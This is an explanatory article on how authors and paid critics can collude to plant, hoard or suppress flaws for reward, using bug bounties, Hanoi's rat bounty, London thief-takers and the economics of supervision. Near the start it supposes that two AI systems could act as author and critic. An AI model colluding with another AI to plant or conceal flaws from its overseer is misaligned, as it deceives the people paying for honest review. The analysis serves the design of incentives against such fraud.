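# How authors and paid critics can collude to create flaws for reward

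## What is the critic paid for, and how can the payment be abused?

People who commission work often cannot judge it alone. A common remedy is to pay a critic for each flaw they find that proves real. Software companies do this on a large scale through bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders who report security flaws. Paying per flaw gives critics a reason to search hard, but it also lets an author profit by putting flaws into the work for a cooperating critic to find and then splitting the money. A critic can also abuse the payment alone, by withholding a finding until the reward rises.

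Suppose a company wants to move its payroll and customer records to new computers over one weekend. It hires a contractor to write the plan, which runs to two hundred pages, and none of the managers who must approve it can follow all of it. So they hire an outside reviewer and offer $1,000 for each flaw the managers can verify. The managers are the overseer, because they commission the work, pay for the criticism and decide whether to accept the plan. The contractor is the author and the reviewer is the critic. Two AI systems could also fill these last two roles.

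The offer relies on flaws usually being much easier to check than to find. Nobody in the managers' office would have noticed that step 40 erases the old customer records before step 55 tests the new copy, but once the reviewer points to the two steps, an engineer can confirm the problem in an afternoon. An hourly fee makes no use of this difference. If a reviewer paid by the hour reports nothing after a week, the managers would struggle to tell whether the reviewer had looked for flaws, since they hired a reviewer because they could not judge the plan themselves.

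Payment by result also leaves critics unpaid when they search and find nothing. In the opinion piece *Bug Bounties and the Cobra Effect*, Brodt (2021) complains that this lets software vendors pay freelancers only for success, when they would otherwise have to pay salaries to security staff.

Critics seem to report more serious flaws when rewards are higher. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty programme, by up to 200% for the flaws with the highest impact. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied 957 security flaws that 487 people reported to the programme in 2023 and 2024, and found that reports of high-value flaws increased after the change. Experienced bug hunters turned to more valuable targets, and strong newcomers joined. The effect of the higher rewards is harder to isolate because Google also launched a separate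 programme for its cloud products that October. An overseer would hope to get more reports of serious flaws by paying more, but higher rewards also increase what a dishonest author and critic earn from every flaw they plant.

### From report to payment

A bug bounty starts with published rules. Each of Google's programmes, as Wang and colleagues describe them, has a table of maximum rewards by type and severity of flaw. When a bug hunter sends in a report, Google's engineers triage it by judging its quality, whether it identifies a real flaw and how much damage the flaw could do. Most reports lead to no bug. The engineers treat findings that share an underlying problem as duplicates. Reviewers then set the reward, and they may add or deduct money for factors such as the quality of the report or the limits on what an attacker could do with the flaw.

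Many firms buy this service from a platform such as HackerOne, which runs bounties for them. HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* describes an automated system that looks at each incoming report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. The system may close the report as a duplicate or as spam, or pass it on to human analysts, who write out the steps that reproduce the flaw, suggest a severity and propose an award from the client's table. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty or Bust! The Art of Triage* explains to clients that only the first report of a flaw earns a bounty. *HackerOne Process*, from the software company GitLab, allows GitLab to pay part of an award at triage and, after 30 days, to pay an approved award before anyone has confirmed the fix.

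The company with the migration plan would do the same on a smaller scale. The reviewer names steps 40 and 55, an engineer runs them on a test machine, the records vanish, and the reviewer gets $1,000.

### Planted flaws, hoarding and drip-feeding

A planted flaw is a real defect that the author inserts so that an allied critic can report it for reward. In the example, the contractor deliberately puts the erasure at step 40 and tells the reviewer where to look. The reviewer pretends to search for a week, reports step 40, collects $1,000 and gives the contractor half. If step 40 would not erase anything, the report is false. If the contractor got the order of the steps wrong by accident, the flaw is an honest mistake and the reviewer has earned the money. If the contractor meant to erase the records but had no critic in mind, that is sabotage, which needs different remedies.

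Hoarding and drip-feeding concern the timing of reports, and a critic can do both without the author's help. Hoarding means withholding a finding in the hope of a larger reward later. For example, the reviewer might notice the erasure in the first week but say nothing until the weekend of the move is close and the frightened managers have doubled the reward. Drip-feeding means reporting findings one at a time to raise the total reward. Suppose the managers pay a fee for each round of review, on top of the $1,000 per flaw, and order another round whenever the last one found a flaw. A reviewer who already knows of six flaws can then report one per round and collect six fees. A delay isn't necessarily hoarding or drip-feeding, since a careful reviewer may need a week to be sure. The flaws a critic withholds may be honest mistakes, but if they were planted, the critic is committing a second fraud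 as well.

In the opposite collusion, suppression, the critic finds a real flaw and stays silent to spare the author. The contractor then gives the reviewer money or favours, the managers pay out too little for flaws, and the plan goes ahead with the erasure still in it. A planted flaw is normally removed once the reviewer reports it, but the managers lose the bounty and the time, and they think too highly of a reviewer who may have searched for nothing else. Hoarding does the same damage as suppression while it lasts, although the hoarder intends to report the flaw eventually.

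False reports are currently the more visible problem. In early October 2026, Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google had stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers. Google had already warned in March of a surge in reports that included hallucinated bugs, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Google's reviewers have to spend time rejecting these reports. Better checking is the right remedy, because a flaw that does not exist will fail a good enough test.

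A planted flaw passes the same test. HackerOne's *Report States* says that the client should regard a flaw as live and reproducible once its report is marked "triaged", and a planted flaw is both. The analysts establish that the flaw exists, that it matters and that nobody reported it earlier, but they don't check how it got there. More accurate verification therefore does nothing against this fraud. It may even help slightly, since a sloppy checker rejects some real flaws and a planted flaw is real. A critic allied with the author also knows the flaw's location in advance and can write an excellent report with exact steps, and Google's reviewers may pay more for a better report. The author can also choose a spot where rival critics are unlikely to look, so the rule about first reports is not much of an obstacle.

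Some bounties have rules about who introduced the flaw. Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* excludes anyone who wrote the buggy code or otherwise helped contribute it to the project. This keeps programmers from collecting on their own bugs, but it is much less clear that it would catch a programmer's friend who never touched the code, because their private arrangement leaves no trace in it. Mozilla also gives itself seven days to find the same bug with its own automated methods, because it wants to pay for flaws it would otherwise have missed. An author who knows which mistakes those methods catch can plant a different one.

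### Cobras and rats

The usual example of a bounty that backfires is a story about cobras in colonial Delhi. British officials, alarmed by the number of cobras, offered money for dead ones, and residents began to breed them for the reward. When the officials found out, they cancelled the offer, the breeders released their now worthless snakes, and Delhi ended up with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named this the "cobra effect" in 2001, and Brodt retells the story as fact to criticise bug bounties.

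The evidence that people bred snakes for the reward is weak. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, traces the allegation to an 1873 newspaper report about Madras. The writer of that report doubted the allegation. The group found no contemporary record of a breeding operation and no prosecution. It has an obvious interest in defending the reputation of snakes, but one of its main documents is easy to check. In 1887 the government of Bombay asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether people were breeding snakes for the reward. The society's secretary, H. M. Phipson, called it "highly improbable" in a reply printed as *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* (1887). Phipson knew of no case of cobras breeding in confinement, and suspected that the rumour came from people who collected wild eggs and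 kept them until they hatched.

Some testimony does suggest that people bred snakes for the rewards. The American journalist William Eleroy Curtis toured India for a Chicago newspaper in the winter of 1903–04 and collected his letters in *Modern India*. In the chapter *About Snakes and Tigers*, he attributes a fall in reward payments in 1901–02 to the discovery that "certain enterprising persons" had been breeding snakes, but he names no person, place or case. A member of Parliament repeated the charge in 1907, this time against snake charmers. In a written answer recorded in Hansard (1907), the minister did not address the breeding and said that rewards for snakes did not usually cost more than £200 a year in the whole of India. A few people may well have bred snakes for money at some point, but this testimony does not support the Delhi story of snake farms and a mass release.

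Colonial Hanoi is a much better case. The historian Michael Vann found about a hundred daily tallies in the French colonial archives of rats killed in the city between the spring and July of 1902, when officials feared an outbreak of plague. He spent years tracing the story through other archives, memoirs and medical records. Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that the city paid roughly a penny per rat and asked only for the tail, because nobody wanted thousands of carcasses at city hall. After about three months, the authorities noticed live rats without tails just outside Hanoi. They then discovered rat farms in the suburban villages and a black market that brought in rats from all over northern Vietnam. In a later conversation with Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Vann added that people were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go to breed.

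The tallies, which peak at 20,114 rats on June 12, 1902, cannot measure how much of the catch was fraudulent, because Vann's story comes in more than one version. In the version on the radio programme Freakonomics, hired exterminators made the recorded kills before the city offered any bounty, but in the conversation with Franceschini, the hundreds of thousands of kills came after the offer. Vann's account of the rat farms does not depend on the tallies.

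Hanoi's rat catchers cheated in more than one way. Some turned in tails from rats that were still alive. Such a tail was false proof, like a false bug report, and the city could have stopped this by demanding the whole carcass. Others farmed rats, which corresponds to planting flaws. Demanding carcasses would not have stopped them, because they could turn in real dead rats.

A cobra breeder could collect the reward without help, and so could a rat farmer, who only had to raise the animal and cut off its tail to earn the penny. Profiting from a flaw planted in the migration plan takes two people, because only the contractor who writes the plan can change it and only the reviewer can claim the reward. Brodt asserts that vulnerabilities, unlike cobras, cannot be bred. That is roughly right for an outsider working alone on somebody else's software, but not for one with a partner on the inside.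 But the partner needs a reason to join in. A contractor who plants the erasure at step 40 will look careless when it comes to light and may lose the next contract over it. The two also have to trust each other, the contractor to keep quiet and the reviewer to share the payment.

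## Has this happened where people are paid to find flaws or offenders?

Partners trusted each other this far in eighteenth-century London, where the state paid private citizens, known as thief-takers, to catch robbers. The thief-taker corresponds to the critic, the robber to the author, and the Treasury to the overseer. This is the best-documented case of planting. In software, there is a comic anecdote about testers and programmers, and a real fraud by a HackerOne employee who planted nothing.

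### The Macdaniel gang

Victims of serious crime in early modern England often did not prosecute. They had to find the culprit themselves and pay court costs, and some did not want to be responsible for a hanging. So in 1692 Parliament offered £40 to anyone who caught and successfully prosecuted a highway robber. Clayton and Shoemaker (2022) estimate in *Blood Money and the Bloody Code* that an artisan's family spent about that much in a year. Between 1720 and June 1752, with some gaps, royal proclamations added £100 to the reward for robberies committed in the streets of London.

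In the years that Clayton and Shoemaker sampled, the courts paid the £40 reward after about 95% of full convictions for highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Seven people typically shared a reward. Judges were supposed to divide it according to what each person had done, but they often signed a list that the claimants had agreed among themselves.

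Stephen Macdaniel (also spelled McDaniel) had long experience of collecting these rewards. He and his associate John Berry had been involved in a scandal over invented crimes in 1747. According to the history site London Lives, Macdaniel also seems to have worked for the magistrate Henry Fielding, who dismissed him in 1751. In July 1754 Macdaniel, Berry, James Egan and James Salmon got two youths, Peter Kelly and John Ellis, to rob Salmon on the highway at Deptford, in Kent, and then had the youths prosecuted. According to a 1756 newspaper report reprinted in the blog post *Thief-taking and thief-making in Deptford* (carolineld, 2009), the gang wanted both the statutory reward and a further sum that the people of Deptford had offered for robbers caught in their parish.

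The extra £100 had lapsed two years earlier, but the scheme could still make money. Courts generally gave the £40 for each convicted defendant, so convicting two youths should have brought £80 from the Treasury. Split four ways, that was £20 each, which would cover an artisan's family's expenses for half a year, and the parish might pay more.

The gang had thus set up the offence it reported, although Kelly and Ellis carried it out. This arrangement was better for the gang than the one open to the contractor with the migration plan, who, as its author, has to sign the faulty step and take the blame for it. Macdaniel and his partners shifted the penalty to Kelly and Ellis, who had no share in the reward and were sentenced to death by the court at Maidstone.

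Joseph Cox, the high constable of the district, uncovered the conspiracy and arrested the four men in August 1754, so the youths received a reprieve before the day set for their execution. The courts then had trouble deciding what crime the gang had committed. *The lives of Stephen M'daniel, John Berry, James Egan*, a pamphlet of 1755, advertises the evidence "on which they were convicted". The title page of Cox's published narrative describes a trial in which the court found the men guilty but, because the case was so unusual, left the sentence to a panel of judges. There seems to have been an inconclusive trial before February 1756, when an Old Bailey jury convicted all four of conspiracy. The court sentenced them to stand twice in the pillory and to give security for three years' good behaviour.

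Macdaniel, Berry and a woman named Mary Jones accused Joshua Kidden, a porter, of robbing Jones. He was hanged on February 4, 1754, still declaring his innocence, and even the prison chaplain believed him. In June 1756 a jury convicted the three accusers of murdering Kidden by their false testimony. The court sentenced them to death, but they were never executed. London Lives suggests two possible reasons: lawyers doubted whether perjury could count as murder, and officials may have feared what the three would reveal about them.

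The gang committed two kinds of fraud. Kelly and Ellis did rob a man on the highway, but only because he had arranged it, so their robbery resembles a planted flaw. Kidden had robbed nobody, so the charge against him resembles a false bug report. An engineer can expose a false bug report by following its steps on a test machine, but a court in 1754 had little evidence besides testimony, and a gang could supply both the witnesses and the victim. Software buyers are therefore better protected against false reports than the Old Bailey was against false charges. A better check would not have helped Kelly and Ellis, because they had committed the robbery.

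The evidence for both frauds is good. Juries convicted the gang in open court, Cox investigated while the witnesses were still alive, and printed accounts appeared within a year or two. The accounts disagree on details. For instance, Cox's title page dates Kidden's hanging to 1756, but the 1755 pamphlet mentions it, so the date of 1754 in London Lives must be right.

The gang's total takings are much less certain. According to the title of a later pamphlet, *Hone's interesting history of the memorable blood conspiracy*, the four men had sworn away seventy lives and received £1,720 from the Treasury. Seventy convictions at £40 would have brought £2,800, so the two figures are consistent only if people outside the gang took a good part of the money. The pamphlet was a polemic, and its numbers are unreliable.

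A generation earlier, Jonathan Wild had both controlled thieves and had them prosecuted. He called himself "thief-taker general" and ran an office that returned stolen goods to their owners for a fee, though carolineld notes that his own gang had stolen many of them. He had as many as 150 thieves prosecuted between 1714 and 1724, including rivals and associates who had fallen out of favour. In the early 1720s, according to Clayton and Shoemaker, he too staged crimes and had innocent men convicted for the reward. He was executed in 1725. Wild had less need than Macdaniel to find a partner he could trust, because he controlled the thieves and could have anyone who crossed him prosecuted for the £40 reward.

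### How common was it?

Historians disagree about how many thief-takers did this. Ruth Paley, whose research on the Macdaniel gang is the standard account, regards the corruption as endemic. She lists twelve leading thief-takers and twenty-two less active ones in London around 1750, and argues that the whole legal establishment must have known about it. She says officials tolerated thief-takers because acting against them could have exposed the corruption of the entire system.

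Clayton and Shoemaker find "little evidence of widespread corruption" beyond the scandals around Wild and Macdaniel. They identified 485 people who shared in rewards at the Old Bailey between 1728 and 1733. More than nine in ten appeared in only one of the 28 court sessions for which lists survive. Most were victims, or bystanders who had answered a cry of "stop thief". Members of a professional gang would have had to appear repeatedly, so gangs cannot have produced most of these convictions.

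That finding is less reassuring about the professionals. By 1749–51, thief-takers and Fielding's officers were involved in five of the eleven London rewards for which full lists of recipients survive. Clayton and Shoemaker accept that nobody can now estimate how many of these men were corrupt. A well-staged robbery would have looked the same in the court's records as a real one, with a victim, a conviction and a list of people to pay. Paley may be right about this small group even though most people who took reward money were honest.

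John Waller's case shows how much a false accuser gained from having partners. Macdaniel could bring a second and a third witness, but Waller worked alone when he repeatedly prosecuted innocent men for highway robbery between 1730 and 1732, and many jurors and judges did not believe him. Several of his cases ended in acquittal, and all but one of the few men he got convicted escaped hanging because the judges doubted his word.

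The rewards also did much of what Parliament wanted. Clayton and Shoemaker compared periods when the extra £100 was on offer with periods when it had lapsed, and found that over two-thirds more people stood trial for highway robbery at the Old Bailey while it was available. Between 1720 and 1751, juries convicted 52.8% of those accused of highway robbery on the full charge, against 32.6% for all offences. The rise in trials may partly reflect a real rise in crime, since the government offered the £100 when it thought robbery was increasing. It may also partly reflect exaggeration, because a victim could make a simple theft qualify for a reward by describing it as violent.

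An official who looked only at the number of convictions could not have told whether it rose because honest people searched more or because others manufactured robberies. Managers who judge a bug bounty by its number of valid reports have the same problem.

### What the authorities changed

Some of the reforms came before Cox made his arrests. In 1749 Fielding gathered a small group of constables and thief-takers, later known as the Bow Street Runners, and paid them a retainer. Berry and Macdaniel may have been among the thief-takers he recruited. Fielding persuaded the Privy Council to stop the £100 proclamations in 1752, and from 1753 the government gave his office £200 a year. These changes did not end payment by result, because the Runners still collected the statutory rewards.

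The scandal did not end the £40 reward either. The state paid about 117 such rewards a year across England in the sampled years before 1754, and about 300 a year between 1780 and 1784. Parliament kept the automatic statutory rewards for 126 years and abolished them only in 1818, 64 years after Macdaniel's exposure. It did so partly out of concern that they encouraged perjury. The government evidently wanted convictions enough to tolerate a good deal of fraud, or at least the suspicion of it.

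For centuries, people accused of serious crimes could not have a lawyer help them at trial. According to the legal historian Langbein, judges began to relax this rule in the 1730s, in part because the reward statutes had made false testimony more dangerous. Defence lawyers could then ask prosecution witnesses about the reward money. In a housebreaking case in the 1780s, the barrister William Garrow asked a thief-taker what price the blood of the accused would fetch, and the jury acquitted.

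Questions of this kind, which could protect the innocent, also helped the guilty. When the notorious highwayman William Page stood trial in 1758, he attacked the main witness as a self-confessed robber with a long connection to the Bow Street office, and won an acquittal. Even an honest thief-taker with good evidence now had to overcome the distrust Macdaniel had caused. An honest reviewer of computer plans would face the same distrust once managers had caught another reviewer planting flaws.

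### The Defect Black Market

The closest story from software is an anecdote from a humorous column. In Visual Studio Magazine's *The Defect Black Market*, Alex Papadimoulis describes an unnamed warehousing and transport company in Northern California that was rewriting its logistics software. The chief technology officer offered $10 to the tester who found each bug and $10 to the programmer who fixed it.

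On the first day of the scheme, testers and programmers each earned $30 to $40. On the second day they double-checked their tests and worked through lunch, and the average rose to $50. By the fourth day the testers could find only a handful of new bugs. At lunch the programmers, who usually ate with each other, went out in pairs with testers. That afternoon the programmers wrote new code containing small, obscure mistakes, which the testers found at once and the programmers fixed just as quickly. The average for the day was $120, or twelve bugs each.

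A programmer called Damon held out at first. Then a tester explained that if Damon wrote "or" instead of "and" in one line of a new module, eight tests would fail and each failure would count as a separate bug, earning them $80 each. A second error would cause six more failures and bring the total to $140 each. Damon was still hesitating when the company cancelled the bonus. Papadimoulis writes that the market lasted five days, although he also says Damon gave in to temptation on the sixth.

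Nobody can check this story, because the column doesn't name the company or give Damon's full name, and the dates do not quite add up. The column also offered readers $100 and a T-shirt for each tale of software gone wrong that it printed, which gave them an incentive to produce such tales. The story illustrates how such a scheme might work, but it is very weak evidence that one did.

The story is a useful illustration because the company had removed nearly every obstacle to collusion. It paid both partners directly, whereas the reviewer of the migration plan would have to pass on the contractor's half in secret. It also paid the programmer to fix bugs that the programmer had planted, and a misplaced "or" is such a common mistake that it would hardly harm anyone's reputation. The planting began only when accidental bugs ran low, so a bounty might work well for some time and go wrong later,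 even if its rules and participants stay the same.

Counting each failed test as a separate bug made things worse. Under Google's rule on duplicates, Damon's first mistake would have earned each partner only $10.

### The HackerOne employee

HackerOne's customers paid outsiders to report security flaws in their software. In a documented fraud in 2022, a HackerOne employee who triaged these reports copied some that described real flaws and sent them to the customers again, outside the platform, under the alias "rzlr".

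The employee had access to the reports from April 4 to June 23, 2022. On June 22 a customer told HackerOne about a suspicious message describing a flaw that the customer already knew of. The Daily Swig's *HackerOne employee stole data from bug bounty reports for financial gain* adds that the sender reportedly used "intimidating language". The customer gave detailed reasons for doubting that the overlap was a coincidence, though two people often find the same flaw independently.

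HackerOne's investigators compared the suspect messages with their access logs. Vice reports that only one employee had opened all the copied reports. The investigators also followed the payments, which tied the false account to the employee, according to Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people's bounties* (2022). The Stack gives the fullest timeline. HackerOne identified a likely culprit within 11 hours of receiving the customer's detailed concerns and cut off the employee's access within a day. By June 29 it had notified seven customers whom it knew or suspected the employee had contacted, and it dismissed the employee on June 30.

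Some of the copies earned money. The Hacker News' *HackerOne Bug Bounty* (2022) quotes HackerOne as saying that the alias received bounties "in a handful of disclosures". The company did not publish the amount.

The general account is credible, though nearly all of it comes from HackerOne's own incident report and it lacks the sworn testimony that the Macdaniel trials produced. The company had an interest in looking quick and thorough, but it had little reason to invent a thief on its own staff, and the complaint came from a customer. On June 28, before the affair became public, a Twitter account under the name rzlr accused HackerOne of making "baseless claims with no details". HackerOne said it would decide with its lawyers whether to refer the matter for prosecution.

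This was insider abuse, and it required neither a planted flaw nor a partner. But it shows how much the fraud depended on keeping the copied reports away from the originals. The software company Sage told The Stack that rzlr had approached it directly on May 9. Sage replied that it paid only for reports made through HackerOne. When rzlr filed the finding there, it duplicated an earlier report by somebody else. Only the first report earns a bounty, so Sage paid nothing.

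A planted flaw would have left the investigators much less evidence. The critic's report would not duplicate an earlier one, because the programmer created the flaw and the allied critic was the first to report it. Access logs would show only that the programmer had worked on code they were employed to write. The payment would go to the critic, who is entitled to be paid for bugs, and the platform's records would not show anything the critic later passed on to the programmer.

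### Why a planted security flaw would be hard to prove

The historical evidence of planting comes from the cases involving robbers and rats. Neither software case has proof that a programmer planted a security flaw for an allied bounty hunter, and Mozilla's rule against paying people for their own bugs doesn't prove that anyone tried it.

A lack of proven cases would still be weak evidence that nobody does this. People uncovered the known frauds through evidence other than the reported item. In Hanoi, officials saw live rats without tails. Cox investigated the accusers when the court had looked only at the accused, and HackerOne's customer had seen the report before. In Papadimoulis's story, the cheats bragged about it in the office. If a programmer and a critic plant one flaw and keep quiet, the result is a valid report, a payment and a repair, the same as for an accidental bug.

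Even a company that suspects collusion would struggle to prove it. Most software projects keep a history of who changed each line, so the company can usually find the person who wrote "or" instead of "and". The history does not show whether the person meant to do it. To prove intent, the company would need payment records, a confession, or messages between the programmer and the person who reported the flaw, and it has little reason to look for them once it has fixed the flaw. A company that did find proof might prefer to dismiss the programmer quietly.

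If there were no publicly proven cases, we could conclude little about how many schemes had happened. Suppose that each scheme has a 2% chance of ever being publicly proven, independently of the others. This figure is invented, since nobody knows the real one. If there had been ten schemes, the chance that none had been proven would be about 82%. With fifty, it would be 0.98^50, or about 36%. An observer who knew of no cases could not confidently tell either situation from one in which nobody had ever tried. With five hundred schemes, the chance would fall below one in ten thousand. On these assumptions, a lack of proven cases would practically rule out five hundred schemes, but there could still have been several dozen successful ones.

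## When does planting a flaw pay the author and the critic together?

An author and a critic have a motive to plant a flaw whenever the reward exceeds their combined losses. It doesn't matter which of them bears the losses, because the critic can compensate the author out of the reward. This tells us when a scheme would be worth trying, though nobody can count the ones that went unnoticed.

### Adding up the scheme

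The model that follows is original to this reference and leaves out a good deal. It starts from the reward, R. The allied critic may fail to collect it, because a rival reports the flaw first or the overseer's engineer wrongly rejects the report. If s is the chance that the ally wins the reward, the pair can expect sR on average. The author loses P when the flaw comes to light. P might include a penalty in the contract, unpaid hours of repair and future work that goes to somebody more careful. Arranging the scheme costs c, which covers the pair's time and the trouble of passing money in secret. Finally, there is a chance q that someone exposes the fraud, and the pair then lose a further F in fines or lost jobs. The joint payoff is

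sR − P − c − qF

and planting pays when this is above zero.

In an invented example, the reward is $1,000 and the allied critic wins it nine times out of ten, so the expected reward is $900. The author loses $300, the arrangement costs $50, and a 5% chance of a $2,000 fine adds an expected cost of $100. The pair therefore gain $450 on average. If the author loses $1,000 instead of $300, they lose $250 on average.

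The formula has no term for how the two divide the money, because whatever the critic hands over, the author receives. But the division affects whether each of them gains. If they share the reward and the other costs equally, the author in the profitable example gets $450 on average, loses $300 and bears $75 of the costs, which leaves $75, while the critic keeps $375. If the author's loss were $500, an equal split would leave the author $125 worse off, but the joint payoff would still be $250, so the critic would have to offer the author more than half. An overseer who wants to deter the pair therefore has to make the joint payoff negative, because if a penalty only makes an equal split unattractive, they will choose a different split.

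### Why a large penalty can backfire

The managers could raise P. If they charge the contractor $2,000 for every flaw, the pair loses $1,250 by planting one, but the contractor also pays $2,000 for each honest mistake.

Suppose the reviewer has found a real mistake. Reporting it earns the reviewer R and costs the contractor P. If the reviewer stays silent, the pair therefore gains P − R, before the cost of the arrangement and any fines. With a penalty of $2,000 and a reward of $1,000, the contractor could pay the reviewer $1,500 not to report the mistake, and each would be $500 better off. If suppressing a mistake carries the same $150 in costs and expected fines as planting one, they still gain $850 together.

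The table keeps the reward at $1,000 and all the other numbers as before, and changes only the author's loss.

| Author's loss per flaw | Joint gain from planting a flaw | Joint gain from silence about a real flaw |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $450 | −$850 |
| $1,000 | −$250 | −$150 |
| $2,000 | −$1,250 | $850 |

If there were no costs, fines or rivals, planting would pay whenever R was larger than P, and silence would pay whenever R was smaller. Only a reward exactly equal to the author's loss would deter both. No overseer could hit that point reliably, because part of the loss is damage to the author's reputation, which is hard to put a figure on. Costs and fines widen the point into a range:

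P − c − qF ≤ R ≤ (P + c + qF) / s

When the author loses $1,000, any reward between $850 and about $1,278 deters both frauds. Doubling the fine for colluding to $4,000 widens this range to between $750 and about $1,389. The fine therefore deters both planting and suppressing flaws, whereas a penalty for the flaw itself deters planting but encourages suppression. However, the fine needs a realistic chance of exposure, because if only one scheme in a thousand comes to light, a $2,000 fine deters the pair no more than a $2 fee on every scheme would.

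The chance of exposure may differ between the two frauds. A suppressed flaw stays in the work, so when the customer records are lost on the weekend of the move, the managers will ask the reviewer about step 40. The reviewer can reply that everybody misses things, which is true, and it would be hard to prove that the reviewer didn't simply miss this one.

A single flat reward also has to cover flaws that cost the author very different amounts. Suppose one flaw costs the contractor only $100, because anyone might make that mistake, and another costs $3,000, because it looks incompetent. The managers can offer at most about $278 without encouraging planting of the $100 flaw. They must offer at least $2,850 to deter silence about the $3,000 flaw, so no flat reward does both. Since the author chooses which flaw to plant, a dishonest author will pick whichever earns the most for the least embarrassment.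 Setting rewards by severity helps only to the extent that severity matches the author's loss, and a serious security hole can come from a single mistyped character that nobody would hold against a programmer.

Rival critics reduce the profit from both frauds. If they cut the ally's chance of winning the reward from 90% to 50%, the gain from planting in the first example falls from $450 to $50. If they have a 40% chance of finding the mistake the reviewer is hiding, silence saves the contractor $1,200 on average instead of the full $2,000 penalty, and the pair's gain falls from $850 to $50. The effect on planting is probably weaker in practice, because an author can plant a flaw where rivals seldom look.

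The examples so far assume that the critic has already found the flaw. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) point out in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* that an author can also pay a critic not to look, which saves the pair the cost of the search. Suppose a search costs the reviewer $200 and has an even chance of finding a mistake that would cost the contractor $1,000. With $150 in costs and expected fines as before, the reward must now be at least $1,100 to make searching worthwhile for the pair, up from $850. That is still below the $1,278 at which planting becomes profitable. If the search costs $400, the reward must be at least $1,500, which is above that threshold, so no reward deters both frauds. Bac and Kucuksenel find that an employer can ignore bribes for not looking when supervision is cheap and likely to turn something up. This example is consistent with their finding,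 and it implies that such bribes are most tempting where flaws are expensive to find, which is also where an overseer most needs a critic.

### Paying both sides, or making one pay the other

In the Visual Studio Magazine story, the company pays the tester and the programmer $10 each per bug, so the programmer's loss P is negative. Together they gain $20 per planted bug, minus the cost of a lunch.

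Raymond Chen, a Microsoft programmer, tried an arrangement that removes this gain. In *Yet another experiment in motivating people to find and fix bugs*, Chen (2009) recalls that in the late 1990s or earlier, he paid testers out of his own pocket for each bug they found in his code that he then fixed. He paid more for better bugs so that testers would not waste time on trivial ones. The project was small, and he thinks he paid a few dozen rewards.

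Since the author pays the reward, it cancels out of the joint payoff. If Chen had planted a bug for a friendly tester, the reward would have passed between them, and together they would have lost P, c and qF, however large the reward. The reward creates no joint motive for silence either, because a tester who keeps quiet loses exactly what the programmer saves. Suppression could still be worthwhile for the pair only if it spared the programmer other losses, such as embarrassment.

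But Chen acknowledges that he had a new temptation. Because he decided what happened to each bug report, he could avoid paying by marking a real bug as invalid or as one he would not fix. He likes to think that he decided on technical merits. Avoiding payment this way would have cheated the tester instead of involving them in the fraud, so the tester had every reason to object. Testers could see how he had resolved a report and could reopen it.

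His post is a short recollection with no bug counts, so we can't learn from it whether testers searched harder or whether the code improved. Unlike the $10 story, though, it is a named participant's account of a real scheme. The scheme would be hard to copy on a larger scale. A contractor who had to pay $1,000 for each flaw in a two-hundred-page plan would probably raise the plan's price to cover the expected payments, so the managers would end up paying for the flaws. They would also need their own engineer to judge the reports, since the contractor could try to avoid each $1,000 payment by disputing the flaw.

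### The economics of bribed supervisors

Economists have worked on the suppression half of this problem since the 1980s. They usually call the overseer the principal, the critic the supervisor and the author the agent. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, published 1986), Tirole argued that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce its efficiency, because they weaken supervision and stop information from reaching the top. In his model, the supervisor either finds hard evidence about the agent or finds nothing conclusive. The supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it, so a corrupt supervisor can be paid only to stay silent.

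Suzuki's *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (2011) gives a particularly simple version. An owner hires a manager without knowing how able the manager is. An able manager can produce a given profit with less effort, and so could pass for a mediocre one and collect the same pay for less work. To prevent this, the owner has to pay an able manager extra, which economists call an information rent. The owner can also hire a supervisor, who sometimes obtains proof of the manager's ability. With that proof the owner stops paying the rent, so an able manager would pay the supervisor up to the full rent to hide it.

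A contract is collusion-proof if the supervisor and the agent cannot gain from such a secret deal. Suzuki assumes that secret payments lose some of their value, so a bribe of t dollars is worth only kt to the supervisor, where k is at most 1. To make the contract collusion-proof, the owner must offer the supervisor a reward of at least k times the rent. If the rent is $1,000 and a bribe loses a fifth of its value, the reward must be at least $800. This minimum is the lower end of the range above in different notation. The rent replaces P, because the agent loses it when the supervisor reports, and the bribe's lost value replaces c and qF.

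Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, give lower and upper limits on a supervisor's reward when bribes can be transferred without loss. An agent will pay up to the whole rent for silence, so the principal has to offer the supervisor an equal reward, in what they call a "bounty-hunter" scheme. If the reward is larger than the rent, the agent and the supervisor can collude to collect it and share the difference. They use this upper limit only as a reason to assume that rewards stay below the rent. They do not discuss agents who plant defects in their work, but the same arithmetic applies, because two people can profit from a bad report when it pays one of them more than it costs the other.

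They also note that the bounty-hunter scheme doesn't benefit the principal, because the supervisor now collects the rent that the agent used to get. An overseer who pays for flaws is better off. For example, the managers who pay $1,000 for the report on step 40 also keep their customer records.

An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993), shows how penalties can backfire. In its model, shareholders use an auditor's report to decide what to pay a manager who knows more than they do. The audit is imperfect, which gives the auditor and the manager room to collude. A larger punishment raises the bribe the manager will offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. Shareholders therefore should not aim for maximum deterrence, even if they can punish without limit. But auditors are useful only when the manager has a lot to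 lose and the auditors have good information. Much as in the table above, some punishment is necessary, but more is not always better. The best contract may combine internal auditors, who cost nothing in the model but may collude, with occasional random checks by external auditors, who are expensive and always honest.

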